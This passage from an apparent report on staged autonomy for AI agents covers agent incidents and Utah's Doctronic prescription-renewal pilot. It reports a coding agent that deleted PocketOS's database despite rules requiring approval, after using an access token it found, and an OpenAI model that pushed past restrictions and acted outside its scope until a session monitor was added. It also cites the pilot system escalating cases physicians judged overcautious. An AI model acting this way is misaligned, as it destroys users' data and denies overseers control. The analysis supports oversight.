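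The second case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database while trying to fix a login problem. The agent's rules forbade destructive commands without approval. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental businesses temporarily lost their bookings and customer records.

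Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the incident as told by Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it access to everything in the account. It then called an old interface that deleted data immediately, although Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the interface. A gateway like AWS's would have prevented the deletion only if every route to the database had gone through it.

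People may also disagree about whether autonomy was the problem. Amazon rejects the Financial Times's account of the Kiro outages mentioned earlier. It attributes one interruption in December 2025, which affected a single cost-tracking service in one region, to a misconfigured role that could have caused the same trouble with any tool. The Stack reports that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Even on Amazon's version, an autonomy level written in a policy document wouldn't have narrowed those permissions.

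These cases made the news because they were dramatic, so they aren't evidence of how often agents exceed their limits. But they do suggest testing those limits before each increase in the agent's autonomy. Someone at the retailer should use the agent's own credentials to try a $101 payment, a second payment and a deletion through every interface those credentials give access to.

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) treat a level as a contract for the same reason in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, their survey of agents that run networks and cloud services. For each level, they specify the permitted tools, the evidence required before an action, the checks that the agent can't bypass, the budget, and the duties for rollout, rollback and audit. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that change live systems. The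 contract is their own proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

### OpenAI's pause and return

Stronger agents make the limits harder to enforce. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods, released only to some of the company's staff. Earlier models gave up when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying, and it sometimes acted outside its assigned scope. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but together led to a result nobody would have approved. This behaviour had not appeared in tests before the release.

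OpenAI withdrew access, a demotion in this report's terms. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and continued monitoring.

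The order of events is a good model for the retailer, especially the return to limited rather than full access. The evidence for the return is thinner. OpenAI gave no numbers, judged the severity itself and replayed failures it already knew about, so the replay is weak evidence about new ones. It reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after access resumed, but that is a short time to look for rare behaviour.

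### Who takes the work back

OpenAI's staff could presumably do without the model for a while, but a retailer that reduces its agent's autonomy at the payment step needs people to approve 240 refunds a day, starting the same afternoon.

Once the rollout is complete, the retailer's employees spend about 281 hours a month on investigations, fraud cases and closures, and about 83 on the remaining payments. That leaves 136 of their 500 hours free, so a manager might cut the team to 400 hours. If the payment step then returned to approval mode, it would need another 360 hours a month, but the team would have only 36 to spare. The team would be short by nearly two full-time employees, and about 6,500 refunds would pile up in the first month. The manager would be under great pressure to switch the system back on before anyone had fixed it.

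These pressures may have coincided at Amazon. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that four serious incidents hit the company's shopping site in one week, after it had laid off about 30,000 corporate workers in four months. An internal note promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements. It says that only one incident involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The report doesn't show that the layoffs caused the incidents, but extra checks need people to carry them out.

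The retailer needs staff who are still in practice, as well as enough of them. Employees who haven't decided an ordinary claim for a year may be slower at it, and some of what they knew, such as the 45-day limit for regular customers, was never written down. The retailer could keep giving them a random 5% of claims, or 500 a month, to decide from scratch. At three minutes each, these would take 25 hours a month and cost $1,000. This would keep staff in practice and give the retailer a control group to compare with the system. For the other hours, it could arrange in advance to borrow trained people from another department, or demote only the type of claim that went wrong.

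## A test case: prescription renewals in Utah

The refund process is an invented example, but Utah is running a real staged rollout where mistakes can injure people. An AI system made by the health technology company Doctronic renews prescriptions there, and the plan is for physicians to review less of its work at each stage.

Utah law normally reserves this decision for licensed people. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive particular rules for a company so that the state can test a technology. The terms for Doctronic are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Federal law could also be an obstacle, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according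 to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What the system may do

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from melatonin and vitamin E to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, which the law restricts because people abuse them.

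A renewal goes like this:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks the name, drug and dose.
3. The system looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
4. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health.
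5. It either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician. The software follows its steps in a preset order, so it is closer to a workflow with model calls than to an agent, although Doctronic describes it as a multi-agent system.

### The three phases

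| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Nearest autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Approval mode |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Limited autonomy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Unattended operation |

The plan has no shadow mode, so the system's first live proposals went to physicians who could see them.

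In the first phase, the agreement requires physicians to review prescriptions for the first 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a report by Politico, instead puts the requirement at the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The drug list has nine classes, so that would have required 2,250 reviews.

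The difference matters most for rare and dangerous drugs. Only five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots. If patients were spread evenly across the list, about seven of the first 250 would be renewing one of them. Even if all seven decisions were correct, that would be compatible with an error rate as high as 35% for those drugs, yet the whole list would move to phase two together.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also differs from the agreement on the second phase, reporting that physicians check 10% of cases instead of the agreed 100%.

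The agreement names the measures for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The state can therefore decide after seeing the results whether they are good enough.

### What the exclusions prevent

People have more reason to lie to get controlled substances than any other drugs. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that outside testers found weaknesses a dishonest user might exploit. The office says hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

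The ban on new prescriptions and changes of treatment limits how severe an error can be. The system can't start a patient on the wrong drug, and a mistaken renewal lasts at most 90 days before it needs renewing again. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

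The most important remaining error is renewing a drug the patient should stop taking. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected, but it may not show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug, and the patient may not mention them either.

A pharmacy can cancel a wrong renewal before the patient collects it, but nobody can reverse the effects of pills already taken. Errors may also take a long time to detect. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the physician who wrote the original prescription gets no alert. Doctronic sends the renewal to Surescripts, where that physician's software can find it, and otherwise relies on the patient to tell the physician.

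The office argues in the memorandum that the exclusions already cover the drugs for which a full health record matters most. Its own proposals weaken that argument, because it wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and to require a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic that was already on it.

For three drugs that prevent clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel), it proposed asking patients about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations before every refill. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. Unlike the three phases, these rules base the amount of checking on the harm each drug can do.

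Refusing a valid renewal can also hurt someone. The memorandum cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. It also reports that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Requiring a full health record could exclude many of these people, so the office recommended that Doctronic instead encourage patients to share their records or take a free remote appointment, and record their reasons if they decline.

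That is a reasonable compromise while physicians review every renewal, but the death estimate is a poor measure of how much good the system can do. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of missed medication comes from friction in getting a prescription, so even by the company's account, most of it has other causes.

### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives these figures:

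| The system's decision | Share of cases | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% | 9%, who wanted more information |
| Escalate | 28% | 69% | 31%, who found it overcautious |

Physicians therefore agreed with the system in about 85% of all cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). In about 9% they thought it had been too cautious, and in about 6% they weren't ready to approve a renewal that it had recommended. The 6% matters more for safety, but it doesn't show that 6% of patients would have received a harmful drug, because these physicians wanted something further, such as a laboratory result.

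A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information and usually thought the request was unnecessary. When the system recommended a renewal, at least one of the two physicians found it appropriate in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare.

The 97% figure is generous because only the refusals got a second opinion, which could only raise the approval rate. A second physician who also checked the approvals might have rejected some of them. If both physicians had been required to approve each renewal, the rate would have been at most 91%.

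The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from information the system had gathered. Seeing the system's recommendation may also have made them more likely to agree with it.

The published accounts don't give the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare says the sample was small. An agreement rate of 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 94% if it were based on 250 recommended renewals, and about 80% to 96% if it were based on 50. Doctronic has to report the numbers of accepted and denied requests to the state every month, so the state could easily publish them.

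*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is a better standard than perfect agreement, since physicians reading the same case often reach different conclusions. But the slides don't include the rate of agreement or identify the cases the state used for the comparison.

### Why 99.2% and 91% aren't comparable

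Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its system's treatment plans had matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The figure comes from a study whose authors include both company founders, and the agreement includes it as part of Doctronic's proposal.

The study covered remote consultations for urgent complaints, whereas the pilot covers long-term medication, so comparing them does not show that the system got worse with real patients. A patient with a sore throat can describe most of what the physician needs to know, but a patient on blood pressure tablets may not know that their kidney function has changed. According to the state's memorandum, a patient's history matters most in chronic care.

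The two percentages also measure different things. In the urgent-care study, the system's leading diagnosis matched the physician's in only 81% of cases. The diagnoses differed in 95 cases but the treatment plans in only four, which can happen when several illnesses call for the same treatment, such as rest and fluids. In the pilot, a physician had to decide whether a particular prescription should go out, and could object because a single test result was missing.

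The 99.2% figure is therefore weak evidence about renewals. A shadow-mode trial on renewal requests would have been a closer test.

### What 250 reviews could establish

Phase one covers 250 patients, and the system recommended renewal in only 72% of cases. If each patient made one request, physicians would review about 180 recommended renewals. If they correctly found no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 1.7%, compared with about 1.2% if they had reviewed 250 renewals.

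The record so far is perfect only if a request for more information doesn't count as an error. If the state counted only the cases in which neither physician was satisfied, the error rate would be 3%, or about five of the 180 renewals, with an upper limit of nearly 6%. Because the result depends so heavily on the definition of an error, the state should write one down before it decides on phase two.

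Even an error rate of 1.2% would produce about nine wrong renewals among the 1,000 patients in phase two, assuming the system again renews 72% of requests. A physician would review each renewal only after it had gone to the pharmacy. A single error rate for all 192 drugs also doesn't show how harmful the errors are. Nine unnecessary renewals of an allergy tablet might do no harm, but nine of a blood thinner could cause a serious bleed.

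### What agreement can't show about patients

Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since their last appointment, but the patient doesn't know and the system has no recent blood test. The system recommends a renewal, and the physician, who sees the same information, approves it. The case counts as a success even if the drug later harms the patient. Having more physicians read the same file wouldn't necessarily help, because the file doesn't show the kidney decline.

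To find such errors, the state needs to know what happened to patients afterwards. When the pilot began, the Utah Department of Commerce promised in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) to track safety, costs and whether patients kept taking their medicine. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents. In its own analysis, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and physicians as minor to moderate risks at worst.

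That is mildly reassuring, but the company has to report only the injuries it learns about, and a patient who collapses may go to a hospital that has never heard of Doctronic. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, once safety was better established. The state may therefore have to decide whether to relax physician review before it has much evidence on outcomes.

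More patients would help only to a limited extent. Even if all 1,250 patients in the first two phases avoided serious injury, the upper limit on the injury rate would still be about 0.24%, or one in 420. The state would also need to compare them with similar patients who renewed through their own doctors, since people who choose an AI service may be healthier or have worse access to care than others. The state acknowledges in its memorandum that nobody knows how this selection affects the results.

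### The critics and the state's replies

The most direct challenge came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which wrote on 20 April to ask for the programme's immediate suspension. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. The board's members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

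The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce answered that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. Officials also said they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks, and invited the board to examine the results.

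This is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but not to the board's objection to later phases, in which renewals would go out before a physician saw them. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made that objection explicitly, warning that human review would become occasional instead of continuous. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

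In partial defence of the system, the state's memorandum points out that many primary care practices already approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. If ordinary practice falls short of the board's description, the system might not lower the standard. But the memorandum acknowledges that pharmacists at least speak to the patient in person and may know them, and that emergency doctors can examine the patient.

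Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised two other problems in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget's summary, she argued that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if its system injures someone. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted product without the scrutiny the product first received.

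The state largely moved towards her position on liability. The agreement had preserved injured patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Renewals cost $4 each, so few patients' six-month fees would have exceeded $200. The memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals, and the state's later slides list updated terms among the improvements to the pilot. Doctronic also carries malpractice insurance, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

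Scope creep is harder to rule out. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe, and his co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune it to approve more renewals. Adding a drug needs the state's written approval. It is less clear whether tuning does, although a system that escalates less often would differ somewhat from the one physicians reviewed. The state says of reducing overcaution that "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

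Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in the journal Health Affairs that AI needs its own licensing system. Utah is considering one, and the state's slides outline a model in which federal regulators evaluate the system's training, the state supervises a "digital residency" and the licensing division handles later violations. A residency is a form of graduated autonomy, since junior doctors work under supervision before they practise alone. But a doctor's licence covers a wide range of work, and an AI system's success with blood pressure tablets is poor evidence that it can manage blood thinners. A licence for software would therefore have to name the tasks, the drugs and probably the version.

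### Where the pilot stands

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that any drug class has moved past full physician review. The pilot was still in phase one in August, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, says a physician must still approve every renewal. The agreement doesn't provide for moving drug classes one at a time.

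The state has started an independent review, which includes checking the data Doctronic reported, but no findings appear to be public. For now, the main evidence on the system's performance comes from the company's own physicians.

The agreement's first 12 months ended on 24 October 2026, and it allowed one extension of up to a year. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that Utah had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from the list. This suggests that the agreement was extended but doesn't confirm it. The state's slides mention only one removed drug.

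Utah has changed how it sets up such pilots. A second renewal service, August AI, will have outside evaluators, better access to health records and a formula for rating the risk of each type of prescription, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). It also needs written approval before it reduces human oversight.

Another company, Nolla Health, may prescribe eight acne treatments applied to the skin. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release, those for the next 400 weekly after release, and then at least 10% each month. Finding no errors in 100 patients would leave an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate, which is easier to accept for a cream that might cause redness than for a drug that might cause bleeding. HealthDay reports that Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot,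 and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.
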